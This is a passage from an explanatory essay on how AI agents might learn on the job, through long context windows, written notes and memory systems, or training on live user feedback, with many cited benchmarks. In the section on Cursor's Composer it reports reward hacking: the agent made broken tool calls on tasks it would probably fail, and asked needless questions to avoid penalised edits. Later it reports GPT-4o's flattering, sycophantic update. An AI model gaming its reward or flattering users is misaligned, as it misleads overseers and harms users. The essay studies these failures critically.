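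The trained model also improved on science problems, from 23.3% to 34.1%, although it was trained only on mathematics. Most of the improvement seems to come from RC itself, since a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 21.5% on the science problems when it answered in one go and 33.5% when it used RC.

RC shows that a model can make progress for much longer than its training runs lasted, but not that it can learn a job. Every round returns to the same problem, and the known answer makes it possible to check during training whether a summary helped. At work, the valuable lesson may concern a task that nobody has thought of yet, so it is much harder to know what the summary should keep. More context also didn't always help in the experiments. The untrained model did worse when the researchers gave it its entire previous attempt instead of a summary. They think this was partly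 because the input became longer than the model was used to and partly because it included distracting text.

### Training on long tasks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that models may get worse on contexts longer than those used in training. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The obvious remedy is to train on longer inputs, which is how NVIDIA improved Nemotron 3.5 Super's score on million-token inputs.

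Training on long documents teaches a model to find information in them, but continuing to act sensibly through weeks of work is harder. Epoch AI cites Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Some began to behave erratically and lost large sums well before their context was full. Users also report that a model can fixate on an earlier mistake in a long conversation until they give up and start a new conversation.

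Epoch AI suggests reinforcement learning on whole long tasks, so that the reward depends on the model staying coherent to the end. Success may be rare on such tasks, so developers may need more attempts, and each attempt is more expensive. Long tasks also slow research. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that experiments are much harder to repeat and improve when a model takes three hours to respond, and he considered this the strongest argument that AI progress will be slow.

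The supervision gap also limits this remedy. Teaching a model this way to use six months of context well requires six-month tasks with a reliable reward at the end, and hardly any exist. Developers could simulate a job and run it faster than real time, but the model would learn only what the simulation included about the job.

### Windows and prices in late 2026

Most leading models accept about a million tokens. EconoTimes (2026) reports that a cloud provider's catalogue lists that limit for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes a cheaper model with the same limit, at $1.50 per million input tokens. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a window of 1.05 million tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. SubQ Savant, which the start-up Subquadratic released in December, has a much larger window of 4 million tokens.

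Companies charge for long inputs in different ways. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra in a short context and $20 in a long one. On Amazon's cloud service, the higher rate starts above 272,000 tokens. Anthropic announced in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* (March 2026) that a 900,000-token request would cost the same per token as a 9,000-token one.

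An agent rereads its context at every step, so the price of rereading matters more than the price of reading. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, new input costs $8 per million tokens and cached input costs $0.20. An agent that took 500 steps in a day with a full million-token window would spend about $100 on rereading. If Anthropic sold a 35-million-token window at the same rates, a year of text would cost $280 to load and $7 to reread at each step, or $3,500 for 500 steps.

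### Finding a fact and applying a lesson

The easiest way to test a long context is to hide something in it and ask the model to find it. Models have become good at this, though not at every length. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 92.6% at 4 million tokens on RULER, a set of artificial tests consisting mostly of such searches. Savant took 10.28 seconds to begin answering at 1 million tokens and 45 seconds at 4 million. This delay grew roughly in proportion to the context's length, whereas with ordinary attention it would grow with the square of the length.

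Finding one item among several similar ones is harder. In the eight-needle version of MRCR, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to repeat its answer to a particular one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that the model of that name scored an average of 77.3% in the 128,000-token test but only 26.6% at a million tokens. A model's advertised context window can therefore be much longer than the part it uses reliably.

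*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different skill, applying what the text teaches. Its 1,899 tasks are based on 500 contexts that experts wrote or adapted so that models couldn't already know the material. A model might have to judge a case under the laws of an invented country, follow the manual for a drone delivery system, or work out a physical law from experimental data. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. They did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks where they had to discover a pattern in data or work out how a simulated environment behaves.

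Length can't be the main explanation, because the inputs averaged only 10,400 tokens and none exceeded 65,000. Finding the right passage doesn't seem to be the problem either. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve methods for searching, reorganising or checking the context added little to giving the model all of it. *Context-CoT* (2026) concludes that being good at long documents is necessary for learning from context, but far from sufficient.

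The low scores exaggerate the failure somewhat. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and a model must meet all of them to pass. A model that met each criterion independently 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.1 is also several generations old, and newer models may do much better. Even so, the results show that a model can have everything it needs in a short context and still fail to apply it correctly, and a longer window wouldn't fix that.

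### What would count as evidence

CL-bench gives the model well-organised material and then sets tasks on it. Learning a job from context requires more, because the material is the model's own untidy experience and the tasks keep changing. Suppose an assistant kept the books of a simulated firm for a year. Researchers could stop it at several points and give it new work, such as invoices from a new supplier whose arrangement with the firm resembled an earlier supplier's. They would repeat each test with the last 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens of its history, and once with no history as a stateless baseline. Subtracting the baseline score from each of the others would give the gain from experience at that length.

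If the case for longer context is right, a bookkeeping assistant will keep improving as it reads more of a firm's history. EdgeBench, a benchmark for agents, tests a small part of this by comparing windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. Two further comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. One would give the assistant an equally long history from a different firm, to check whether it had learned about the original firm or just benefited from more examples of bookkeeping. The other would replace the history with a two-page handover note from an experienced bookkeeper. If the note worked as well as 10 million tokens of history, the firm would need someone to write good notes more than it needed a longer window. If the assistant stopped improving at 100,000 tokens, that would count more heavily against the proposal, and would fit critics' argument that a context can't hold new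 concepts, however long it is.

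## The case for tools and written memory

An agent could write a two-page handover note that takes far less compute to read than ten million tokens of history. Supporters of tools and written memory want agents to learn this way, with the model's weights fixed and its context fairly short. What the agent learns goes into the harness, the software around the model that gives it files and programs to use. Some tools test the agent's work and return a result, while others store its experience as notes, documents, code or written procedures.

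### Feedback during the work

A compiler rejects a faulty program and gives the line where it stopped. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof, and a simulator or an experiment can show whether a design works. An agent can use these tools on a task that no developer prepared for training. RLVR often reduces these results to a pass or a fail, but an agent working on a task can read the whole error message and correct itself after one failure.

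*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far feedback from running code can replace an answer key. In its system, ACE, a model writes lessons from its own attempts. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, file and other applications, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without lessons and 57.2% with lessons based only on what happened when its code ran. Lessons that also drew on the correct answers raised the average by only another 2.2 points, to 59.4%.

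The right answers mattered more on FiNER, where the model sorts items in financial filings into 139 categories and gets no error message for a wrong choice. The model scored 70.7% without lessons. ACE raised this to 76.7% when it was given the right answer after each question, but lowered it to 67.3% without the answers, because misleading lessons can build up. On a second finance test, which involved calculation, ACE gained 11 points even without the answers. Still, tools can only correct mistakes they can detect. Accounting software, for example, will reject a tax code that doesn't exist but accept a valid code that is wrong for the invoice.

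### One lesson, from failure to reuse

Suppose an agent enters invoices for a firm. An invoice from a Danish supplier fails with the message "tax code S20 not valid for this supplier". The agent searches the manual, tries two other codes and, after nine tool calls, succeeds with R20.

The agent then writes a lesson. The template for failures in *MemRL* (2026) records the task, what went wrong and the approach that failed. Using it, the agent would record that S20 failed for a foreign supplier and that R20 worked. A month later, an invoice arrives from Portugal. The agent searches its notes for foreign suppliers, finds the lesson and enters the invoice in three steps instead of nine.

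The agent's weights haven't changed, but it has done better on an invoice it had never seen. The wording of the note made this possible. A note saying "Use R20 for the Danish supplier" would not have helped with Portugal, and one saying "R20 works when S20 fails" might have caused a mistake on some other invoice.

### How agents keep their notes

The simplest memory is a notepad, one or more files that the model can edit freely. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a folder that outlasts its context window. Before the harness clears the context, the agent must update a file called CONTINUATION.md, which it can read when it resumes. It may also create, search and revise other files.

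A model that rewrites all its notes at once can ruin them. In a test reported in ACE, an earlier system called Dynamic Cheatsheet shrank its notes from 18,282 tokens to 122 in one rewrite. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored with no notes.

ACE avoids full rewrites by keeping a playbook of short, separate entries. Each has an identifier and counters for how often it helped or did harm. One model plays three roles:

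1. The generator attempts a task and flags the entries that helped or misled it.
2. The reflector studies the attempt and works out what to learn from it.
3. The curator turns those lessons into a few additions or corrections, and ordinary code merges them into the playbook.

The code also removes near-duplicate entries. The playbook grows long, but the model can reuse most of its KV cache. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of input tokens came from the cache, which cut the input cost by 82.6%.

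A model can't fit unlimited notes in its context, as Lampinen points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, so a system with a larger memory must select which notes to include. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used design. After each exchange, a model reads the new messages, the ten before them and a summary of the conversation, and extracts facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system finds the ten most similar memories, and the model adds the fact, updates an old memory, deletes one that the fact contradicts, or does nothing. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the $k$ memories closest to it in meaning, a method called top-k retrieval.

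In tests by its developers on conversations of about 26,000 tokens, Mem0 answered 66.9% of questions correctly, compared with 72.9% for a model that read the full conversation. But the slowest 5% of answers took at least 1.4 seconds with Mem0 and at least 17 seconds with the full conversation.

In April 2026, Mem0 stopped updating and deleting memories. Mem0 said that overwriting had sometimes erased key information and that deletion had removed facts that mattered later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the system now keeps both facts with their dates and reconciles them at retrieval. It can fetch up to 200 memories, using about 7,000 tokens per question.

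### Searching a long input with code

An agent can also keep the raw record and write a program to search it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the input as a variable in a Python session. At first, the model sees only the input's length, a short sample and instructions for reaching the rest. It then writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces. The code can call another model on each piece and save the answers in other variables. Only a short extract of what the code prints is added to the main model's context.

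GPT-5 couldn't fit 1,000 documents, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens, in its context. With the recursive method, it answered 91.3% of questions about them correctly, at an average cost of $0.99. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better, at 94.0%, when it had the documents in a file. The calls to other models made more difference on a task that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a 32,000-token text, where GPT-5 alone scored 0.1, OpenCode 4.8 and the recursive method 58.0.

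The method can also make a model worse at some tasks. On a test of long reasoning, it raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but cut its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints about how to divide the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0%. Letting the called models make further calls helped GPT-5 on the pairs task, but *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports that with two other models it led to redundant calls, long delays and a sharp rise in token use.

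Code can therefore solve much of the problem of accessing a year of an agent's accumulated text, some 35 million tokens. But the agent still has to know what to look for. If nobody has noticed that foreign suppliers need a different tax code, for example, the agent must find that pattern in the raw invoices each time the pattern is needed.

### What a file offers that weights don't

The firm's bookkeeper can find the line about R20 in the agent's notes and correct it. If a client asks the firm to erase personal data, someone can delete the entries that contain it. Removing a fact from a model's weights is much harder. Like a long context, notes keep what the agent learns about one firm private and leave the model's other abilities intact.

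Written notes can also remain useful after the model is replaced. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skill packages, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent opens when it judges them relevant. Packages written by people improved results for all 18 combinations of model and harness, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. A firm that switches model suppliers could therefore keep its procedures and expect some benefit from them.

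Notes that a model writes may transfer less well to other models. In *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) built memories with one model and had others answer questions from them. With many memory systems, changing the model affected the score more than it did when the model searched the raw history.

### The saxophone objection

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a model can't build up new skills by passing itself notes. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next student, who has never played either. Every student is still a beginner, however good the notes become. A model with fixed weights is in the same position at the start of each session, so Patel wants experience to change the weights.

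Some failures of coding agents fit this picture. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, examined attempts that narrowly failed. In one, the agent wrote code that retried after a failure, when it should have renewed a login token before it expired. The agent lacked good engineering judgement, not a fact about the project. The project's written guide never turned a near miss into a success.

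But a language model is rarely a complete beginner. An experienced saxophonist playing a borrowed instrument can use a written note saying that one key sticks, and much of what an employee learns about a firm is similarly useful to someone who already has the basic skills. An agent can also leave behind a script that does the difficult part, which a saxophonist can't do for the next student. The objection is strongest for abilities that the model lacks and can't put into words or code.

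Supporters also reply that developers can train models to use notes better. A developer could give a model one task, let it write notes, give it a second task with those notes, and reward success on both. This training would change the weights once, before release. The model would then learn each job through its notes.

Luo and colleagues tried something close to this. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on shopping, coding, research questions and machine-learning projects too long for its context, rewarding it only for the result. Average success rose from 17.4% to 54.4%. Adding a memory system to the untrained model raised success only to 19.7% with Mem0 and 17.8% with Letta Code. The share of attempts in which the model wrote an optional note, then found and used it, rose from 8.0% early in training to 20.9% late in training.

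The files account for only part of that improvement. A model trained on the same tasks to compress its context, without using files, reached 48.0%, so much of the gain probably came from practice on the tasks. The experiment supports the claim that models can learn to take better notes. It didn't test whether notes from one task help with the next, because the folder lasted for only one long task at a time.

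Rewarding good notes is itself difficult. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) explains that a long record may contain hundreds of useful facts, while a test asks about only a few. Nobody can tell from a wrong answer alone whether the writer left the fact out, worded it badly or kept an old version, or whether the reader failed to find or use it. The method therefore tests each batch of notes on many questions designed to expose these faults. As with the summaries in RC, nobody in a real job knows in advance which details will matter, so training the note-taker brings back part of the supervision gap.

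### The same model with and without notes

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of writing skill packages on 83 SkillsBench tasks. In the paper's own method, an agent tries a package, studies the failures, revises the package and submits each revision to an independent reviewer. Khatri tested a simpler kind of note, the AGENTS.md file that many software projects keep to guide coding agents. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed.

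| Source | Notes added | System | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Packages by people | Average of 18 | 33.9 | 50.5 |
| Tao and colleagues | Packages by people | GPT-6 Luna | 45.5 | 56.4 |
| Tao and colleagues | Packages the agent wrote before the task | GPT-6 Luna | 45.5 | 42.9 |
| Tao and colleagues | Packages revised after trial runs | GPT-6 Luna | 45.5 | 60.7 |
| Khatri | Project guide | Claude Code | 53.3 | 55.6 |
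| Khatri | Project guide | Codex | 58.8 | 56.9 |

A model gained nothing by writing down what it already believed. Li and colleagues found that three other systems did 8 to 12 points worse with packages they had written beforehand. Sometimes the agent never opened the package, and sometimes the package contained errors stated with confidence. Notes helped when they contained new information from a person who knew the work or from trial runs. The trial runs needed an automatic checker, though, so this result doesn't extend to work nobody can check quickly.

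The project guides made no measurable difference, which fits Khatri's finding that the near misses reflected a lack of skill, not of knowledge about the project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen et al., 2026) also found that such files generally don't raise success, and that they add over 20% to the cost. With only 17 tasks, Khatri's study couldn't rule out a moderate benefit, and it would have missed even a 30-point effect nearly half the time. One guide did include a useful warning, of the kind a colleague would give on the first day, that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that guide, Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45, though this comparison covers only five tasks.

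### When a lesson goes out of date

If an update to the accounting software replaces R20 with a new code, the agent's note becomes wrong, but the note's past success still gives the agent a reason to trust it. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tools that had changed since the agents last used them. After one earlier task with the old version, they succeeded 46% of the time, and after ten, 26%. When the tool hadn't changed, they succeeded at least 97% of the time. Most of the memory files the agents wrote contained the old field or value.

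A better-written lesson can reduce the damage. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5 playing a game in which a control reverses direction between levels. In all three runs, the agent carried the old direction into the next level and failed. In two of them, it then changed its script to require the direction each time, and at the following reversal it found the right one within a few moves. In the third, it replaced one fixed value with another and failed again. The bookkeeping agent should likewise record where to look up the current code for foreign suppliers, not only that the code is R20.

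### Counting the cost

Notes cost something to write, and the agent also has to search them on tasks where they turn out to be useless. Let $w$ be the cost of writing a lesson, $r$ the cost of searching the notes on each task, $s$ the saving when the lesson applies, and $p$ the share of tasks to which it applies. After $N$ tasks, the net saving is

$$N(ps-r)-w$$

The R20 lesson saves six steps beyond those spent on the search. If the search takes one step, $s$ is seven. When half the invoices come from abroad, the agent saves an average of 2.5 steps per invoice and soon makes up for the steps it spent writing the lesson. When only one in ten comes from abroad, it loses an average of 0.3 steps per invoice, however long it works. A memory with many useful lessons can spread the steps spent on each search across those lessons, but a cluttered memory makes searching slower and mistakes more likely.

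Estimates of when a memory system becomes cheaper than rereading a whole conversation vary widely. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) puts the point at 13 turns for a 30,000-token history and 9 turns for a 500,000-token one. In one 400-turn conversation measured in *Total Recall at What Cost?* (2026), the memory systems Mem0 and Hindsight became cheaper at turns 82 and 356 respectively, though in some other settings Hindsight never became cheaper.

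Rereading everything is also a weak baseline. He et al. instead compared 11 memory systems with a plain search of the raw history, using three models and three sets of questions. The memory systems scored higher in only 9 of 99 comparisons. Some had lost information while writing, and others had reworded or scattered it, which made it harder to find. Most of the questions were about past conversations, which favours searching the original words, so written lessons meant for new tasks might do better.

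*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests that possibility more directly by giving agents research tasks with relevant memories, shuffled memories or no memories. For Opus and GPT-5.6-Sol, relevant memories barely improved the final results over having none. The comparison covered only four tasks, which is too few to settle the question.

A simulated year of bookkeeping would test both written memory and long context, especially if some of the firm's rules changed halfway through. The agent would do the same new work once with no memory, once with a search of its raw records and once with its own notes. Each version would have the same token budget, which would include the tokens spent writing and reading notes. If written memory works as its supporters hope, the agent with its own notes will complete the most tasks, including kinds it hasn't seen before, and will recover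 after the rules change.

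## The case for learning from real use

A simulated firm contains only the problems its designers thought to include. In a real firm, people accept an assistant's suggestion, correct it, undo it an hour later, or give up and do the job themselves, and months later the project succeeds or fails. Supporters of learning from real use think these reactions and results are the supervision that current training lacks, and most want developers to use them to change the model's weights.

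Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the most valuable information appears only after release. Until then, nobody knows what a firm will use the model for, how work there gets done, or which mistakes the model will make. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a lab's computing goes to running models for users, and almost none of it helps improve the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting classroom case studies and has never had an internship.

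### Rewards from consequences

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, make a broader argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think a strong system will outgrow any fixed collection of data, so it needs a source that improves as it does, such as its own experience. Their example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and produced 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

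Most tasks have no equivalent of a proof checker, but Silver and Sutton argue that the world is full of other measurements, such as costs, error rates, exam results, sales and hours of sleep. They contrast these "grounded" rewards with human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to. For example, an expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was dry is giving a grounded reward, even though the report is a human opinion. Raters can't reward a good strategy that looks wrong to them, so training on prejudgement limits the model to strategies they recognise as good.

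A single measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a reward function that combines measurements to suit what the user asked for. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the reward function itself. In symbols, with $\phi$ for the settings of the reward function and $\theta$ for the agent's weights:

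$$\max_{\phi}\; U\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big),\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(o_t)\Big]$$

The agent learns to maximise the reward $r_\phi$ from its observations $o_t$, and the outer step picks the $\phi$ that maximises user satisfaction $U$. A little human feedback could therefore direct a lot of learning.

Silver and Sutton's proposal is a sketch of a research programme, and no experiment has tested it on long office work. It doesn't require new weights, since they count adapting in context as learning. They concede that experience is slow. A drug trial doesn't get shorter because a clever agent designed the drug. A court verdict is as grounded as a reward can be, but a two-year case produces only one.

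### One keystroke as a reward

The best-documented working system, Cursor's Tab model, learns from much quicker feedback. Cursor makes a code editor with AI built in, and Tab predicts the programmer's next edit. If the prediction looks good enough, the editor displays it, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on programmers' responses to its suggestions.

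Wrong suggestions break a programmer's concentration, and sometimes no model could predict what the programmer will do next. In those cases it is best to show nothing. An outside analysis in 2022 found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate filter for this, which hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead wanted Tab itself to learn when to show nothing.

A simplified version of its reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

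$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to others elsewhere in the code.

Training changes the weights by the policy gradient, a standard result in reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

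$J$ is the average reward, $s$ the state of the programmer's code, $a$ what the model did, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ would do it. Each update makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The formula holds only for suggestions that came from the current weights, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and watch people use it before taking the next step. In 2025 one round took one and a half to two hours.

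The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. This is a useful improvement in when the model makes suggestions, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can learn a new skill this way. The training also more or less rewarded acceptance.

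### Live training for a coding agent

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reported that Cursor had extended the approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Developers can copy a programmer's computer almost perfectly for training, but not the programmer who directs the agent and gets annoyed with it. Live training uses the real one. Each round has four steps:

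1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of use.
2. Cursor's software turns those responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

A round takes about five hours, so the model can change several times a day. Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are small and reported without margins of error. Edit survival is closer to a grounded reward than a keypress is, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether survival and dissatisfaction were also in the training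 reward, so the figures may show only that the model got better at what it was trained on.

Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded any example with a broken tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, because those failures then never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating the broken calls as bad examples.

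The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid being penalized for bad code by asking a question instead of editing. It began asking for clarification to put off risky edits. Some of those questions were presumably useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and without intervention the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

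Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training. A simulated test records a higher score, while a real user who wanted working code will complain. That seems right for crude tricks. But a user may not complain about an unnecessary question that takes half a minute to answer. Cursor caught this trick because it was tracking how often the agent made edits.

Live training hasn't replaced practice in simulation, even at Cursor. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, attributes the model's improvement to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods, and doesn't list live use as a cause. The model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 did.

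### One objective, millions of users

Patel says that every online-learning product that has shipped had to learn the same thing from millions of people. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose users accept 30% of an assistant's work and a change to the model would raise that to 31%. A developer would need about 33,000 verdicts on each version, or 66,000 in total, to detect the improvement by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). Tab receives 66,000 requests in about 14 seconds, though not every request produces a suggestion. A firm of 50 people who each give one verdict a week would need 25 years. Training is harder than this test because it has to work out which of billions of weights to change, rather than check one change that somebody has already thought of.

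The firms would also teach different things. One needs tax code R20 for foreign suppliers, while another's software gives R20 a different meaning. If the firms share one set of weights, such lessons partly cancel out unless the model can tell from its context which firm it is working for. Separate weights for each user would avoid the conflict but leave each set with very little data. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, though they report no results yet. They think live training suits these versions because the data come from the people the model will serve.

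Commercial incentives discourage learning from real use. Lambert notes in his Interconnects post that large AI companies save money by serving a few models to many customers, so a separate model for each customer suits them badly. Firms that already refuse to let suppliers train on their data have a further reason to hold back, because a shared model trained on one firm's correspondence might reveal some of it to another. Cursor already sells privacy as a feature. Its Teams plan includes a "team-wide privacy mode", according to ChangeRadar's *Cursor*, a record of the product's prices. If the firms with the most unusual and valuable know-how are the most likely to refuse, models trained on live use will learn mainly from ordinary work.

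### Frequent retraining and learning on the job

A company can train its next model on records of how people used the last one. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* describes a hypothetical case where Anthropic adds successful sessions from its coding agent, Claude Code, to its fine-tuning data and releases a new model every month. The post accepts that this could produce very strong coding agents but denies that it would let them take over whole jobs. It argues that retraining improves a model's general understanding of how the world works, but that knowledge of the present situation, such as what has happened on a project and where things stand now, exists only in the context and is lost when the context is gone.

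Lambert similarly reserves the term "continual learning" for a model that is updated from its own use. He expected longer reinforcement learning runs to let companies release models more often, which would feel like continual learning to users, but he thought the real thing would take an unpredictable scientific breakthrough.

Cursor's system falls between these descriptions. It updates the weights from use every few hours, but when a programmer corrects Composer in the morning and gets a new version in the afternoon, that correction is only one of a great many training examples. The new version may be slightly less likely to make that kind of mistake with anyone, but it won't have learned that this team's payments module breaks if someone renames a column. Similarly, retraining the bookkeeping assistant on everyone's corrections could teach it to check for special tax rules before filing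 a foreign invoice. It would still need notes, a long context or its own weights to learn that this firm uses R20.

The general lesson, to check for special rules, is still valuable because it would help in thousands of firms, and no one had to write a benchmark for it. So retraining on logs can close the part of the supervision gap where many workplaces need the same thing.

### One verdict on a week's work

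Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, an agent could work alongside someone for a week and get a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down on Friday. After a thumbs-up, the developer would transfer what the agent had learned that week into the main model's weights, perhaps by self-distillation. The model would get better at work slightly outside its earlier training, which would prepare it for work slightly further outside that training, and so on.

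The trouble is that a week may involve a thousand decisions. With one reward $R$ for the whole attempt, the basic policy-gradient update is

$$R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

and every decision $a_t$ is multiplied by the same $R$. If the agent insulted a supplier on Tuesday and the week went well anyway, training makes the insult more likely. Researchers call the problem of working out which steps deserve the reward credit assignment.

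Repetition helps to solve this in simulation, where the same week can be run a thousand times. Attempts that include the insult will do a little worse on average, and the difference eventually shows. Repetition isn't an option for a real week or a court case, which can't be rerun.

Slow verdicts also make frequent updates harder. On a five-hour cycle, Cursor could release more than 30 new versions of a model before a week-long task ended, and the verdict would then apply to a version long out of use. The developer must either update less often or learn from out-of-date attempts. Lambert lists learning from out-of-date attempts and credit assignment over millions of tokens as the two bottlenecks that optimists expect to be overcome. He worries more about credit assignment, because a sparse reward gives training more room to reinforce odd intermediate behaviour that nobody notices.

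Silver and Sutton want to revive an older remedy, the value function, which estimates from the current situation how well things will turn out. If the estimate falls sharply just after the agent sends an email, training can penalize that action without waiting for the project to end. A program used this idea to reach a superhuman level at backgammon. However, that program could play itself as often as needed, while learning to predict a lawsuit's outcome from the current state of its file would take many finished lawsuits. Silver and Sutton also suggest that the agent could learn a model of its surroundings and test actions in it first, which works to the extent that the model is accurate.

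Cursor uses a more direct method in Composer 2.5. In an attempt with hundreds of tool calls, one call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward. So Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to behave at that step as it would have with the hint. This form of self-distillation gives a precise correction, but only if something has located the mistake. That is easy when the computer returns "Tool not found" and much harder when the mistake was to trust a supplier's delivery date.

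Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but more reliable, because users will be judging a finished result instead of a single edit. More reliable feedback would still leave credit assignment as hard as before.

### When users reward the wrong thing

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

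The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This was an early assessment, not a controlled experiment, so nobody knows how much the buttons contributed.

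OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on the automatic tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

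Users usually give a reply a thumbs-up before they have acted on it. In Silver and Sutton's terms, this is much closer to judging a cake by its recipe than by eating it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback, and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's encouragement may feel differently about the advice six months later, but few people will go back to rate it then.

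The episode also gives some support to learning from real use, because two days of deployment revealed a problem that weeks of testing had missed. But people at OpenAI had to interpret what they saw and overrule the ratings. Silver and Sutton's scheme has a weakness here because it would correct a bad reward through user satisfaction, which was part of what went wrong.

Lambert would rather the public didn't have this kind of learning while companies' incentives stay as they are. Social media feeds already learn continually from people's reactions, and a chatbot that did the same would add private conversation and a far more capable optimiser. He prefers assistants that remember past chats without changing their weights or, in time, models that learn on the user's device.

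### Learning from accepted cheating

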